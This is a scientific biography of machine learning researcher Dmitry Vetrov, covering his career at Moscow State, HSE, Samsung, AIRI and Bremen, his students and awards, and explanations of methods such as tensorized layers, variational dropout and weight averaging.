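# Dmitry Vetrov: a scientific biography

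## How did Dmitry Vetrov enter machine learning and found his research group?

Dmitry Petrovich Vetrov is a Russian machine learning researcher who combines neural networks with Bayesian statistics, which describes unknown quantities with probabilities and updates them as data come in. He founded the Bayesian Methods Research Group at Moscow State University, later moved it to HSE University, also in Moscow, and is now a professor at Constructor University in Bremen. The researchers he trained are at least as important to his influence on Russian machine learning as his own papers. His HSE University staff profile, *Dmitry Vetrov*, lists eleven doctoral theses completed under him between 2019 and 2024. In 2025, the technology company Yandex gave him and others a Hall of Fame award for helping to establish machine learning as an academic field.

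### Pattern recognition at the Computing Centre

Vetrov dates his interest in machine learning to 2000. In a 2017 interview, HSE University's *Machine Learning Algorithm Able to Find Data Patterns a Human Could Not*, he recalled seeing an algorithm find patterns in data that a person does not see. He felt he had access to hidden knowledge that nobody else could reach, which was reason enough for "the ambitious young man that I was" to devote his life to the field. He also liked its practical uses, such as weather forecasting and fighting bank fraud.

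That same year he took a part-time job as a technical assistant at the Dorodnicyn Computing Centre of the Russian Academy of Sciences, which he kept until 2007. He studied at Moscow State University's Faculty of Computational Mathematics and Cybernetics, and spent the summers of 2005 and 2006 as an intern at the University of Wales, Bangor. The Computing Centre had a group working on pattern recognition, an older name for sorting objects into classes. Vetrov's co-authors there included Vladimir Ryazanov and Dmitry Kropotov, who wrote *Extended Bayesian Framework for Automatic Tuning of Kernel Data-Mining Methods* with him in the Centre's Situation Recognition Department.

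Vetrov received his Candidate of Sciences degree, a Russian research degree roughly equal to a PhD, from Moscow State University in 2006. Math-Net.Ru's *Vetrov Dmitrii Petrovich* lists the speciality of his thesis, *The relation of accuracy and stability of the classification algorithms*, as discrete mathematics and mathematical cybernetics. Neither that record nor the HSE profile lists a supervisor. Ryazanov published with him in those years, but that does not establish who supervised the thesis.

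The thesis's research question is easier to reconstruct, from its title and the papers around it. A classifier learns from examples whose classes are already known. If it classifies them all correctly, it may have found a real regularity, or it may have memorised the examples and be useless on new ones. Accuracy on the training examples is not enough to distinguish these cases, so another measure is needed. Stability (roughly, how little the answers change when the data change a little) is a natural candidate. The question is then how accuracy and stability are related, and whether improving stability requires giving up some accuracy.

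Vetrov's oldest paper on Math-Net.Ru, a solo paper from 2003, concerns "correct" recognition algorithms with minimal instability. Two years later, in *Convex cluster stabilization of classification algorithms*, Vetrov and Kropotov (2005) combined several classifiers into one collective decision, aiming to improve both stability and training accuracy, and tried the method on some well-known classification problems. In *The use of stability principle for kernel determination in relevance vector machines*, Kropotov, Vetrov and colleagues (2006) applied the same principle to a Bayesian classifier, using it to choose the kernel, the function that measures how similar two objects are. The thesis topic thus seems to have led fairly directly into the Bayesian work that gave his group its name.

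### Bayes' theorem and its price

In 2007 Vetrov and Kropotov taught a one-semester course at Moscow State University and wrote a textbook for it, *Байесовские методы машинного обучения* ("Bayesian Methods of Machine Learning"). The textbook is a good guide to what the group's first students had to learn.

Let $\theta$ be an unknown quantity and $x$ the data. Bayes' theorem is

$$p(\theta \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta}.$$

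The prior, $p(\theta)$, describes what one believed about $\theta$ before seeing the data. The likelihood, $p(x \mid \theta)$, is the probability of the data given a value of $\theta$. Multiplying the two and dividing by the total over all values of $\theta$ gives the posterior, $p(\theta \mid x)$, which describes what one should believe after seeing the data.

The chapter on probability, Vetrov and Kropotov's *Байесовский подход к теории вероятностей* (2007), has an example about a man called John and his burglar alarm. A burglar always sets it off. An earthquake sets it off one time in ten, and nothing else does. On any given day the chance of a burglar is 0.0002 and the chance of an earthquake is 0.01, so the chance of a false alarm on a day without a burglar is $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$. The alarm rings. Then

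$$p(\text{burglar} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{1 \times 0.0002}{1 \times 0.0002 + 0.001 \times 0.9998} \approx \frac{1}{6}.$$

The probability of a burglary has risen from a prior of 0.02% to a posterior of about 17%, but a false alarm is still five times more likely. Over lunch, a friend tells John that crime in his district is ten times the city average, which raises the probability to about 67%. Then the radio reports an earthquake, which could have set off the alarm, and the probability falls to about 2%. John goes back to work reassured, but comes home to find his flat burgled. His arithmetic was correct, but his model assumed that burglaries and earthquakes are independent. In his city, burglaries are more common during earthquakes, so the 2% estimate was too low.

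John's denominator had two terms, but a classifier may have hundreds of adjustable weights, and its denominator is then an integral over every possible combination of them. Vetrov and Kropotov put the limit of accurate numerical integration at about five to ten dimensions. The number of points to evaluate grows too fast, since a grid with ten values per weight has ten billion points for ten weights and $10^{100}$ for a hundred.

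Sometimes the integral can be solved exactly. If a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the coin then lands heads $m$ times in $n$ tosses, the average of the posterior is $(m+1)/(n+2)$. Three heads in three tosses give an estimate of 0.8, where simple counting would give a rather implausible 1. But this works only when the prior and the likelihood fit together, and in most models of any complexity they do not.

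Variational inference gives up on the exact posterior and looks for the best available substitute. One picks a family of manageable distributions $q(\theta)$ and uses the identity

$$\log p(x) = \mathcal{L}(q) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}(q) = \int q(\theta) \log \frac{p(x,\theta)}{q(\theta)}\, d\theta.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term measures how far $q$ is from the true posterior. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. We cannot compute it directly without the posterior, but the left-hand side does not depend on $q$, so raising $\mathcal{L}(q)$ lowers the divergence by the same amount. $\mathcal{L}(q)$ depends only on $q$ and the joint distribution $p(x,\theta)$, which the model supplies, so we can maximise it instead of computing the intractable integral.

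A common choice of family treats groups of unknowns as independent, $q(\theta) = \prod_j q_j(\theta_j)$. The best factor, with the others held fixed, then satisfies

$$\log q_j(\theta_j) = \mathbb{E}_{i \neq j} \log p(x,\theta) + \text{const},$$

where the expectation averages over all the other factors. Since each factor depends on the rest, one updates them in turn until they settle. In the textbook's worked case, a linear regression, the weights come out with a normal distribution and the strength of the penalty on them with a gamma distribution, although nobody assumed either shape in advance. The method has a cost, of course. Whatever dependence the posterior has between the groups, the approximation loses.

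In 2007 this recasting of inference as optimisation was one chapter among twelve, but it became more important later. In the 2017 interview Vetrov explained that from about 2012 researchers combined it with stochastic optimisation, which can handle very large problems, and that this allowed Bayesian methods to be used with big data and neural networks. Until then, by his account, the methods had needed too much computation to be used on anything but small datasets.

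### The ICML paper of 2007

In 2007, Vetrov and Kropotov presented *On One Method of Non-Diagonal Regularization in Sparse Bayesian Learning* at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences and the best-known venue for Vetrov's early work. The paper improves on the relevance vector machine, a classifier that Michael Tipping proposed in 1999.

Such a classifier computes a weighted sum of fixed "basis" functions of an object, $\sum_j w_j \varphi_j(x)$, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the result. With many functions and few examples, the weights can fit noise, so one penalises large weights. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior centred on zero, and a coefficient $\alpha$ sets how narrow the prior is. Tipping gave every weight its own $\alpha_j$ and chose them all by maximising the evidence, which is the probability of the observed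 classes averaged over the prior. Most of the $\alpha_j$ then go to infinity and their weights go to zero, leaving a sparse classifier with only a few active functions.

In the textbook's chapter on the same idea as the paper, Vetrov and Kropotov set out three objections to Tipping's method. It needed 20 to 50 rounds of training, each of which required fitting a full logistic regression. It could not directly use the Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and usually gives sparser classifiers. It also picked a different classifier if one replaced the basis functions with linear combinations of them, even though the set of possible classifiers stayed the same.

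Their idea was to stop penalising individual weights. A weight may matter a great deal in one combination with other weights and not at all in another, so the combinations are the better target. The procedure goes like this. First fit the weights with no penalty. Near this best fit the logarithm of the likelihood is close to a quadratic function, a smooth hill, and the eigenvectors of its matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) point along the hill's axes. Take these axes as new coordinates $u_j$, with $h_j$ for the curvature along each, and give each coordinate its own independent prior. The evidence now splits into a product of one-dimensional integrals with a single $\alpha_j$ in each, so one can solve for every coefficient separately, and only once. For a Gaussian prior the answer is explicit:

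$$\alpha_j = \frac{h_j}{h_j \hat{u}_j^2 - 1} \ \text{ if } h_j \hat{u}_j^2 > 1, \qquad \alpha_j = \infty \ \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $\hat{u}_j$ is the unpenalised estimate. The condition has a simple reading. Since $1/h_j$ is roughly the variance of the estimate, the method keeps a direction only if its estimate lies more than one standard deviation from zero. Suppose $h_j = 4$. An estimate of 1 survives, and the penalty shrinks it to about 0.75. An estimate of 0.4 fails the test and goes to zero. Written in terms of the original weights, the penalty matrix has entries off its diagonal, hence the paper's title.

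Kropotov and Vetrov reported that their method, with either a Gaussian or a Laplace prior, performed comparably to the relevance vector machine, trained faster and gave classifiers that were sparser, in the sense of having fewer degrees of freedom. Each remaining direction generally mixes all the weights, however, so the classifiers may still have to evaluate every basis function and are not necessarily faster to use.

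The textbook also describes the new method as invariant under linear transformations of the basis functions, which seems too strong. The invariance holds for rotations and for rescaling all the functions by the same factor, but a general linear transformation does not map the old Hessian's eigenvectors to those of the new one, so the method can return a different classifier.

Vetrov and Kropotov extended the idea in the next chapter, where they used the evidence to choose among all Gaussian priors centred on zero, whatever their axes. Oddly, the prior they called "ideal" allows movement in only one direction, so the classifier has at most one degree of freedom. Later, in *An efficient method for feature selection in linear regression*, Vetrov, Kropotov and Ptashko (2009) started from an extended version of Akaike's information criterion, a non-Bayesian rule that balances a model's fit against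 its complexity. Their method gave results similar to the relevance vector machine's, and in the non-diagonal case the two were identical.

### A team of students

Vetrov said in 2017 that after he defended his thesis, "they allowed me to take a team of students under my wing". He placed this nearly ten years earlier, which agrees with the founding date of 2007 given in his lecture slides, *Bayesian Networks and Low Rank Structures (Part 1)*, and in those of his student Mikhail Figurnov, *Глубинное обучение и байесовские методы* ("Deep Learning and Bayesian Methods"). In his view, machine learning in Russia was far behind the rest of the world at the time.

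Vetrov had just become a researcher at the faculty where he had studied. Kropotov, his co-author since at least 2005, was more a partner than a recruit. He shared the lecturing in 2007, and HSE University's *Dmitry Kropotov* lists him as a researcher at Moscow State University. Of the first students, Vetrov singles out Anton Osokin, who became a well-known researcher. By 2010 Vetrov, Kropotov and Osokin were publishing together on automatically determining the number of components in a mixture of normal distributions and, with Dmitry Laptev, on variational methods for dividing an image into regions.

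The 2007 course shows how they prepared newcomers. Each of its twelve lectures included a refresher on related mathematics, such as matrix identities or coding theory, because students could not be expected to know all of it. The exam covered the refreshers too. The syllabus ran from ordinary linear regression to the lecturers' own results, including the non-diagonal method, which was presented at ICML that year.

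Vetrov became an assistant professor at Moscow State in 2011 and an associate professor in 2014, the year he also began teaching part-time at HSE University. From 2010 to 2012 he headed a laboratory part-time at the NBIC centre of the Kurchatov Institute, a large state research institute in Moscow. He remembers the group growing slowly at first and then rather fast. His 2014 slides list eight students, five PhD students, one researcher and one associate professor. Three years later Figurnov counted 29 people, 20 of them bachelor's or master's students.

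## Which posts and honours has he held since 2014?

In 2014 Vetrov still worked mainly at Moscow State University and part-time at HSE University. By 2016 he was a research professor at HSE and had left Moscow State. Since then he has usually held more than one post at a time, so the dates below overlap. Most of the dates come from his HSE profile, which does not list his jobs at the Samsung AI Center, AIRI and Constructor University.

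| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | Moscow State University | Associate professor |
| 2014–2016 | HSE University | Associate professor, part-time |
| 2015–2016 | Skoltech | Associate professor |
| 2016–2018 | Yandex | Leading researcher, part-time |
| 2016–present | HSE University | Research professor |
| 2017 to 2023 or later | HSE's Centre of Deep Learning and Bayesian Methods (at first a laboratory) | Head |
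| 2018–2020 | Samsung-HSE Laboratory | Head |
| May 2018, end date unclear | Samsung AI Center Moscow | Leader of machine learning research |
| 2021 or 2022 to at least 2023 | AIRI | Leading researcher, group leader |
| By 2025, to the present | Constructor University, Bremen | Professor of Computer Science |

### From Moscow State to HSE

Vetrov left the Moscow State staff in 2015, after eight years, for an associate professorship at Skoltech, a graduate university in Moscow. In 2016 he moved to the research professorship at HSE. From 2016 to 2018 he was also a part-time leading researcher at Yandex, the company behind Russia's main search engine, but his profile gives no details of that job. While he was running the Samsung-HSE Laboratory, the Yandex School of Data Analysis, the company's training school, listed him as the lecturer of a Bayesian methods course he had designed.

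HSE gave Vetrov's research group a formal place soon after appointing him. On 23 December 2016 the university's Academic Council approved an International Laboratory of Deep Learning and Bayesian Methods, which he headed from 2017. HSE University's *About the Centre* describes the laboratory as established on the basis of his group, so at first it was largely the Moscow State team in a new institution. It also took on people who had not taken his courses, such as Pham Cong Thang, who arrived in September 2017 for a postdoctoral fellowship in text and image processing.

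The laboratory combined Bayesian methods with neural networks. Training an ordinary neural network produces a single value for each weight, even where the data barely constrain it. In a Bayesian neural network, the weights have a probability distribution instead, and its width shows how uncertain they are. The group used variational inference to approximate this distribution.

By March 2021, HSE had turned the laboratory into the Centre of Deep Learning and Bayesian Methods. The Centre's interests have widened to include tensor decompositions, which store large arrays of numbers compactly, and diffusion models, which generate images or text by learning to remove noise. HSE also set up a joint laboratory within the Centre with Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, to apply machine learning to financial services.

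### Samsung, inside and outside the university

From 2018 Vetrov worked with Samsung in two capacities, at the Samsung-HSE Laboratory and at the Samsung AI Center Moscow. The laboratory was part of HSE University, and Samsung funded it. The Center was the company's own research centre and opened on 29 May 2018, shortly after the laboratory was founded.

Members of Vetrov's group staffed the laboratory, which studied Bayesian inference in neural networks. In its announcement, HSE University listed weaknesses of neural networks that this approach might fix. Networks can memorise noise in their training data, be very confident when they are wrong, and make decisions that are hard to interpret. They are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone slightly alters an input to fool them. HSE acknowledged that nobody had "ready answers yet" to any of these problems.

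HSE said in the announcement that Bayesian inference could compress a neural network about a hundredfold without making it less accurate. It added that neural networks could also help Bayesian inference by bringing the approximate posterior closer to the exact one.

Vetrov was pleased above all that Samsung would let the laboratory "focus exclusively on basic research". He said large companies usually try to use scientists to solve specific applied problems. Geunbae Lee, the head of the AI Center at Samsung Research, said that Samsung could not keep up with its competitors by using ready-made models, and that working with universities gave it "exclusive access to technologies created in partner laboratories". Exclusive access is a little at odds with basic research at a university, which normally ends in open publication. Lee may have meant early access, or rights to particular software,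 but the announcement does not define the term.

The AI Center was a more conventional corporate operation. Samsung had opened similar centres in Cambridge and Toronto earlier that month, and planned to put AI into all its products and services by 2020. The Moscow centre was to work on computer vision and basic algorithms, for uses including robotics and driving assistance. Vetrov led its machine learning laboratory. Victor Lempitsky led a separate group for computer vision, learning and telepresence, technology that makes distant people seem present.

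HSE University's *HSE Professor to Head Up Machine Learning Research at Samsung Centre* reports that Vetrov's job was to direct work on deep learning and on Bayesian methods that scale to large problems. He was also to devise new ways of describing neural networks with probabilities, and to see that Samsung's development tools made use of them. The HSE laboratory was supposed to be free of this sort of applied responsibility. The separation was never complete, because students could take internships in both places and some of the Center's employees were to teach at HSE.

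Samsung's opening announcement described joint laboratories at HSE, Moscow State and the St Petersburg branch of the Steklov Mathematical Institute as part of the Center, but its later account of its AI forum treated them as separate. The later description fits the other evidence better, since the job list in Vetrov's HSE profile places the HSE laboratory under the university's Faculty of Computer Science and doesn't mention the Center.

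His time at the laboratory ended in 2020, but it is unclear when he left the Center. A bibliographic database's page, *Dmitry P. Vetrov*, lists the Center as a former affiliation, but it also lists HSE as former, which HSE's own records contradict, so it is weak evidence. Collaboration with the Center continued after he joined AIRI. In 2023, conferences accepted two papers on generating sound that his AIRI group had written with Samsung AI Center researchers.

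### Three annual reports from AIRI

AIRI is a Moscow research institute whose stated mission is to create "universal AI systems that solve real-world problems". Its annual report for 2022 lists Vetrov as a leading researcher and the only named head of a group for probabilistic methods of machine learning. That was the institute's second year, so he must have joined in 2021 or 2022.

AIRI's *Annual report* (2023) is less clear about who led the Probabilistic Learning group. The list of group leaders gives only Vetrov's name for it, but the chapter on results describes the group as "led by Aibek Alanov and Dmitry Vetrov". Alanov was then one of Vetrov's doctoral students and completed his thesis in 2024.

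AIRI's *Annual report* (2024) no longer lists Vetrov as a group leader or Probabilistic Learning as a group. Alanov leads a group called Controllable Generative AI, which looks like the old group under a new name, because two of its projects, one on editing photographs and one on transferring hairstyles between them, had appeared under Probabilistic Learning a year before. Vetrov is a co-author of both papers, and of another on finding low-energy shapes of molecules. This shows that he was still working with people at AIRI, but not that the institute still employed him, since a paper can easily come out a year after its author has left.

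The group's main project in 2022 was to adapt StyleGAN2, a neural network that generates realistic faces, to draw the same faces in other styles, such as that of a Pixar film. The usual approach was to retrain about 30 million weights for each new style. Vetrov's group instead trained a list of about 6,000 numbers. AIRI described this as a thousandfold reduction, but by its own figures the reduction was about five-thousandfold.

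### Bremen, and what remained at HSE

Vetrov is now a Professor of Computer Science at Constructor University, a private university in Bremen. Neither Constructor University's *Prof. Dr. Dmitry Vetrov* nor HSE's pages about him give a starting date or his own reason for moving.

Vetrov probably started in Bremen between late 2022 and 2025. Constructor University's *Introducing New Professors at Jacobs University* (2022) lists three new professors for September 2022, and he is not among them. The earlier limit is weak, since universities do not necessarily announce every appointment. Jacobs University took its present name that November, as the German science news service idw reported. Vetrov had the Bremen title by 2025, when HSE used it in announcing his latest award. Kropotov, his co-author since the Computing Centre, is also in Bremen, where Constructor University lists him as a lecturer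 with an office in the same building.

Since taking the Bremen post, Vetrov has remained a research professor in HSE's Big Data and Information Retrieval School. He is also an "academic supervisor" in the AI and Digital Science Institute, the part of the Faculty of Computer Science to which the Centre now belongs. For 2025/26 his profile lists a course, Bayesian Methods for Machine Learning, for fourth-year students of applied mathematics and of economics. It is unclear how much of it he teaches himself, because HSE also names Alexander Oganov, a younger researcher at the Centre, as a lecturer on a course with the same title.

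HSE's pages list different heads for the Centre. The job list in Vetrov's profile has him as head from 2017 to the present, while the Centre's own page lists him as founder and Alanov as head. The Centre's page is more likely to be current. The job list evidently hasn't been updated in a long time, since it omits both AIRI and Bremen, and by November 2024 the heading of the same profile no longer mentioned that he ran the Centre.

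The handover took place between 2023, when HSE University still described Alanov as a junior research fellow at the Centre, and May 2025, by which time the Centre's website named him as its head. It probably happened no later than November 2024, if the heading is reliable. Alanov therefore succeeded Vetrov, his former supervisor, at both AIRI and HSE within about two years. Vetrov seems to have kept his research group, since HSE wrote in 2025 that he "leads a research group in Bayesian methods".

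### Honours

Most of Vetrov's honours come from his current or former employers. HSE gave him its Best Teacher award for 2019 and again for 2019–2020. The exceptions are his election to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, and an award from the publisher Elsevier.

Max Welling, a well-known machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, nominated Vetrov for ELLIS. HSE University reported the election without a date, but the order of news items on his profile places it between a science festival in 2020 and 30 March 2021. ELLIS exists largely to keep AI talent in Europe, since many top laboratories and doctoral programmes are in North America. Election is recognition by fellow researchers rather than a prize for a particular result. Vetrov spoke mainly of how membership could help HSE's doctoral students, who might go on exchanges with other members' groups.

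HSE also called him the first Russian scientist to join ELLIS, which is plausible but hard to confirm. ELLIS now lists at least two other members at Russian institutions, but does not show when they joined. They are Anton Osokin at HSE, who was one of Vetrov's first students, and Mikhail Burtsev at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT). "Russian scientist" could also include the many Russian researchers at universities in Western Europe, but HSE most likely meant the first member working in Russia.

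On 30 March 2021, Vetrov was among the winners of the Research Excellence Award Russia, presented by Elsevier, which runs the citation database Scopus. He won for his "contribution to the development of a globally relevant research topic", convolutional neural networks, which are used mostly for images. He described the work more broadly, as shrinking a trained network without harming its results, combining many networks without using more memory, and explaining odd effects that appear during training (HSE University, 2021).

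HSE added that his papers had received almost 1,200 citations in the previous year, according to Google Scholar. It did not explain how Elsevier chose the winners in his category, so it is unclear how much citations counted. Vetrov dedicated the award to his past and current students, saying that without them "I would not achieve even a tenth" of what he had done in recent years.

Vetrov's two most recent honours are both from Yandex, where he worked until 2018, and belong to the same series of prizes. The company created the Ilya Segalovich Award in 2019 and named it after one of its founders. According to Yandex's *Third Ilya Segalovich Award Honors New Winners*, it recognises new talent and outstanding research supervision. Vetrov won it in 2022 and received a million roubles.

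Vetrov almost certainly won the Ilya Segalovich Award as an academic supervisor. HSE University's *Three HSE Researchers Receive Ilya Segalovich Award* (2022) does not state his category, but only students and academic supervisors could compete. Alexey Naumov, an HSE associate professor who won in the same year, described it as an award for supervisors and said that students had nominated him. Maxim Kodryan, who was writing his doctoral thesis under Vetrov, also won that year.

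Yandex had renamed the award the Yandex ML Prize by 2023. In 2025 it focused the prize on teachers and added a Hall of Fame for people who have significantly influenced machine learning as an academic discipline and the training of specialists. Vetrov was one of the first three people named to the Hall of Fame, with Konstantin Vorontsov of Moscow State and MIPT and Andrey Raigorodskiy of MIPT. Each received a grant to use Yandex's cloud computing service.

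Yandex was hardly a neutral judge of Vetrov. HSE University's *HSE Lecturers Awarded Yandex ML Prize 2025* (2025) reports that the prize panel included heads of Yandex's educational programmes and lecturers from its School of Data Analysis, where his Bayesian course is taught. However, the company also hires many of the people Russian lecturers train. Alexander Krainov, its director for AI technology development, said that Yandex can see the effect of good teaching in new employees' skills.

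## Who studied and worked with him, and what did they produce?

ML Anthology's *Vetrov, Dmitry P* lists 32 conference publications from 2007 to 2025. Vetrov is the last author of 20 and the first author of none. In machine learning, the first author usually did most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher who supervised it. The papers described below don't describe each author's contribution, so author order and a few notes about equal contributions are the main evidence of what he contributed.

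Many of his co-authors were his doctoral students. HSE University lists eleven completed theses by his students. Mikhail Figurnov's was the first, in 2019, followed by Kirill Neklyudov's in 2020 and Alexander Novikov's in 2021. Arsenii Ashukha, Dmitry Molchanov, Ekaterina Lobacheva and Nadezhda Chirkova have theses dated 2022, and Kirill Struminsky, Maxim Kodryan and Aibek Alanov have theses dated 2024. The remaining thesis, a 2021 work on generative models for drug discovery, is listed without its author's name. Five more students have theses in progress.

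Pavel Izmailov and Timur Garipov, younger members who wrote some of the group's best-known papers, are not on that list. Andrew Gordon Wilson, then at Cornell University, and Christian Naesseth of the University of Amsterdam were outside collaborators. Grigory Bartosh published with Vetrov's Moscow students in 2023 and now works with Naesseth in Amsterdam, but still co-authors papers with Vetrov.

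In the 2017 interview by HSE University, Figurnov said that he, Vetrov and Pushmeet Kohli had found a way to compute a convolutional layer, the basic building block of image-recognition networks, for only part of an image. They still had to decide which parts to compute. Figurnov found an answer while he was an intern at Google, after his manager sent him a DeepMind paper about a different type of network. The resulting network automatically adjusts how much computation it uses for each region, so it can use less on empty sky than on the objects in front of it.

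### Courses and summer schools

Vetrov and Kropotov first taught their Bayesian course at Moscow State in 2007. Vetrov later taught Bayesian methods at HSE and at the Yandex School of Data Analysis, where he added a mini-course on combining them with neural networks. Students could join the group early. Novikov, for example, joined in about 2012, in his second year at university, and was put on a project whose mathematics the team had to work out as they went along.

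By 2017 the students were largely teaching one another. Vetrov told HSE University that they met every Wednesday to discuss an article released on Monday, and that "sometimes they even invite their academic supervisor". The group also holds a regular research seminar, and HSE University's *Scientific activity* page links to its archives from 2016 to 2026.

Two projects were meant for people outside Moscow's universities. In 2017 Novikov was preparing a course on applied Bayesian methods for the online platform Coursera, which he hoped would bring more people into the field. That August the group held its first summer school on Bayesian methods in deep learning. It lasted five days and brought 96 participants from 8 countries to Moscow. The second school, in 2018, lasted six days and was in English.

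Samsung supported the third school, which Vetrov headed. According to Innovation Campus' *Deep Bayes Summer School*, applicants had to pass tests and write a motivational letter, and those accepted came from countries including the United States, India, China and Japan. The organisers put the lectures on YouTube.

### Tensorizing neural networks

In 2015, fully connected layers took up most of the memory that large image-recognition networks needed, and 89% in the widely used VGG networks. Such a layer computes $y = Wx + b$, where the matrix $W$ has a separate weight for every pair of input and output.

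*Tensorizing Neural Networks* (2015), by Novikov, Podoprikhin, Osokin and Vetrov, shows how to store a layer's weight matrix as a tensor train, a compact format for large arrays that the mathematician Ivan Oseledets described in 2011.

A matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns has 1,048,576 weights. Since $1024 = 4^5$, five digits from 0 to 3 can identify any row, and five more can identify any column. With rows and columns numbered from zero, row 27 is 00123 in base 4 and column 6 is 00012. Pairing the digits by position gives (0,0), (0,0), (1,0), (2,1) and (3,2).

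Each of the five positions has a "core", a set of 16 small matrices, one for every possible pair of digits. To find a weight, one takes the matching matrix from each core and multiplies the five together:

$$W(t,\ell) = G_1[i_1,j_1]\,G_2[i_2,j_2]\,G_3[i_3,j_3]\,G_4[i_4,j_4]\,G_5[i_5,j_5].$$

The size of the small matrices is called the rank. With rank 8, the first is a row of 8 numbers, the middle three are 8 by 8, and the last is a column of 8, so their product is a single number. The cores together hold

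$$16 \times 8 + 3 \times (16 \times 64) + 16 \times 8 = 3{,}328$$

numbers, about 315 times fewer than the full matrix. In exchange, the weights can no longer vary independently, and a lower rank leaves them less freedom.

Novikov and colleagues trained the cores directly instead of training a full matrix and then compressing it, so they never had to store the large matrix or its gradient. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their network with 12,602 parameters had an error rate of 1.6%. An earlier compression method, which forces random groups of weights to share a value, had an error rate of 2.79% with about the same number of parameters.

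The most striking result came from VGG-16, whose largest layer has about 103 million weights. A tensor train of rank 2 replaced them with 528 numbers, a 194,622-fold reduction. The top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label is not among the network's five best guesses, rose only from 11.2% to 11.5%. But the whole network became only 3.9 times smaller, because the other layers now took up most of the space. Compressing a second layer, with rank 4 in both, made the network 7.4 times smaller and raised the error to 12.3%. The abstract reports a 200,000-fold reduction of one layer "leading to" a sevenfold reduction of the network, but these figures come from different set-ups.

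The gain in speed depended on how many images were processed at once. On an ordinary processor, the rank-4 layer cut the time for a single image from 16.1 milliseconds to 1.2, but the time for a batch of 100 only from 97.2 to 94.7.

In 2016 Garipov, Podoprikhin, Novikov and Vetrov extended the method to convolutional layers. The tensor train was soon one of several options, and *Semi-tensor Product-based TensorDecomposition for Neural Network Compression* (2021) lists others that also work well. But *On Model Compression for Neural Networks* (2023) still uses the 2015 layer and calls the tensor train the state of the art among such decompositions.

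### Variational dropout

In *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017) looked for weights they could remove from a network. A tensor train, by contrast, keeps every weight but computes them from shared parameters. Molchanov and Ashukha contributed equally, and Vetrov was again the last author.

Dropout is a common way to stop a network from memorising its training data. In its original form, it switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. A later version multiplies by random noise instead, which amounts to replacing each weight with

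$$w = \theta\,(1 + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1),$$

where $\theta$ is the weight's average value and $\alpha$ sets the amount of noise. In 2015 Diederik Kingma, Tim Salimans and Max Welling showed that this is a form of variational inference, with the noisy weights as the approximate posterior. That made $\alpha$ something a network could learn. They had trouble training with large values, however, and kept $\alpha$ at 1 or below.

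Molchanov and colleagues removed the limit and gave every weight its own $\alpha$. If a weight's $\alpha$ grows without bound, the weight becomes almost pure noise and would spoil the predictions. Training therefore pushes the weight's average to zero, and the weight can be deleted.

They had to solve two problems to make this work. One was that the gradient with respect to $\theta$ contains the factor $1 + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\varepsilon$, which varies widely when $\alpha$ is large. They rewrote the weight as $w = \theta + \sigma\varepsilon$, with $\sigma^2 = \alpha\theta^2$, and treated $\sigma$ as a learned parameter. This keeps the weight's distribution the same but makes the factor exactly 1.

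The other problem was the Kullback–Leibler term in the training objective, which has no exact formula here. They fitted a new approximation that is accurate for all $\alpha$, because the existing ones were accurate only for small $\alpha$. The term favours large $\alpha$, so a weight stays precise only if precision helps to explain the data.

After training, they deleted every weight with $\log \alpha$ above 3, which means $\alpha$ above about 20. For example, a weight with $\sigma = 0.1$ and an average of 0.5 has $\alpha = 0.01/0.25 = 0.04$, so they would keep it, but if its average were 0.02, $\alpha$ would be $0.01/0.0004 = 25$ and they would delete it.

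Vetrov's early work on the relevance vector machine had a similar aim, and the formulas for linear regression are almost the same. In that model, though, the $\alpha$ coefficients belong to the prior, and fitting them to the data can cause overfitting. Here the prior is fixed, and the $\alpha$ values only describe the approximate posterior.

| Network and data | Reduction in weights | Error before | Error after |
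|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, handwritten digits | 68 times | 1.64% | 1.92% |
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 280 times | 0.80% | 0.75% |
| VGG-like network, small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 48 times | 7.3% | 7.3% |

In 2018, HSE advertised hundredfold compression without loss of accuracy. That figure is within this range, but only LeNet-5 among these three networks reached it. Molchanov and colleagues also counted deleted weights rather than measuring file size or speed. Deleting weights leaves scattered zeros, which do not necessarily make a network faster. Training took about twice as long per step. Larger networks had to start from a trained version, because otherwise the method deleted too many weights before training had made them useful.

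They also trained the networks on images with random labels, which ordinary networks can memorise. Their method deleted every weight, so the network made the same prediction for every image. This suggests that the method discourages memorisation, but a network that had already memorised the labels could keep them.

Later in 2017 Neklyudov, Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov published a method for structured pruning, which removes whole groups of weights and so is more useful for speeding up networks. In 2018 Valery Kharitonov, Molchanov and Vetrov replaced the unusual prior with an ordinary Gaussian one. *Bayesian Sparsification Methods for Deep Complex-valued Networks* (2020) extended the approach to networks that calculate with complex numbers.

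### Stochastic weight averaging

The group's next well-known method was much simpler. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small batches of examples. Practitioners normally lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, over time so that the weights settle, and then keep the final weights.

In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018), Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues kept the training steps large towards the end and averaged the weights along the way. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and Garipov contributed equally, Vetrov was fourth author and Wilson was last, so Vetrov is less prominent in the author order than in the two earlier papers.

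The procedure is as follows. Train a network normally for about three quarters of the usual time. Then continue with a constant, fairly high learning rate, or one that repeatedly falls and jumps back up. At the end of each pass through the data, or of each cycle, update a running average of the weights:

$$w_{\text{SWA}} \leftarrow \frac{n\,w_{\text{SWA}} + w}{n+1},$$

where $n$ is the number of networks already in the average. Many networks also store statistics about their internal signals, and these need one more pass through the data to recompute.

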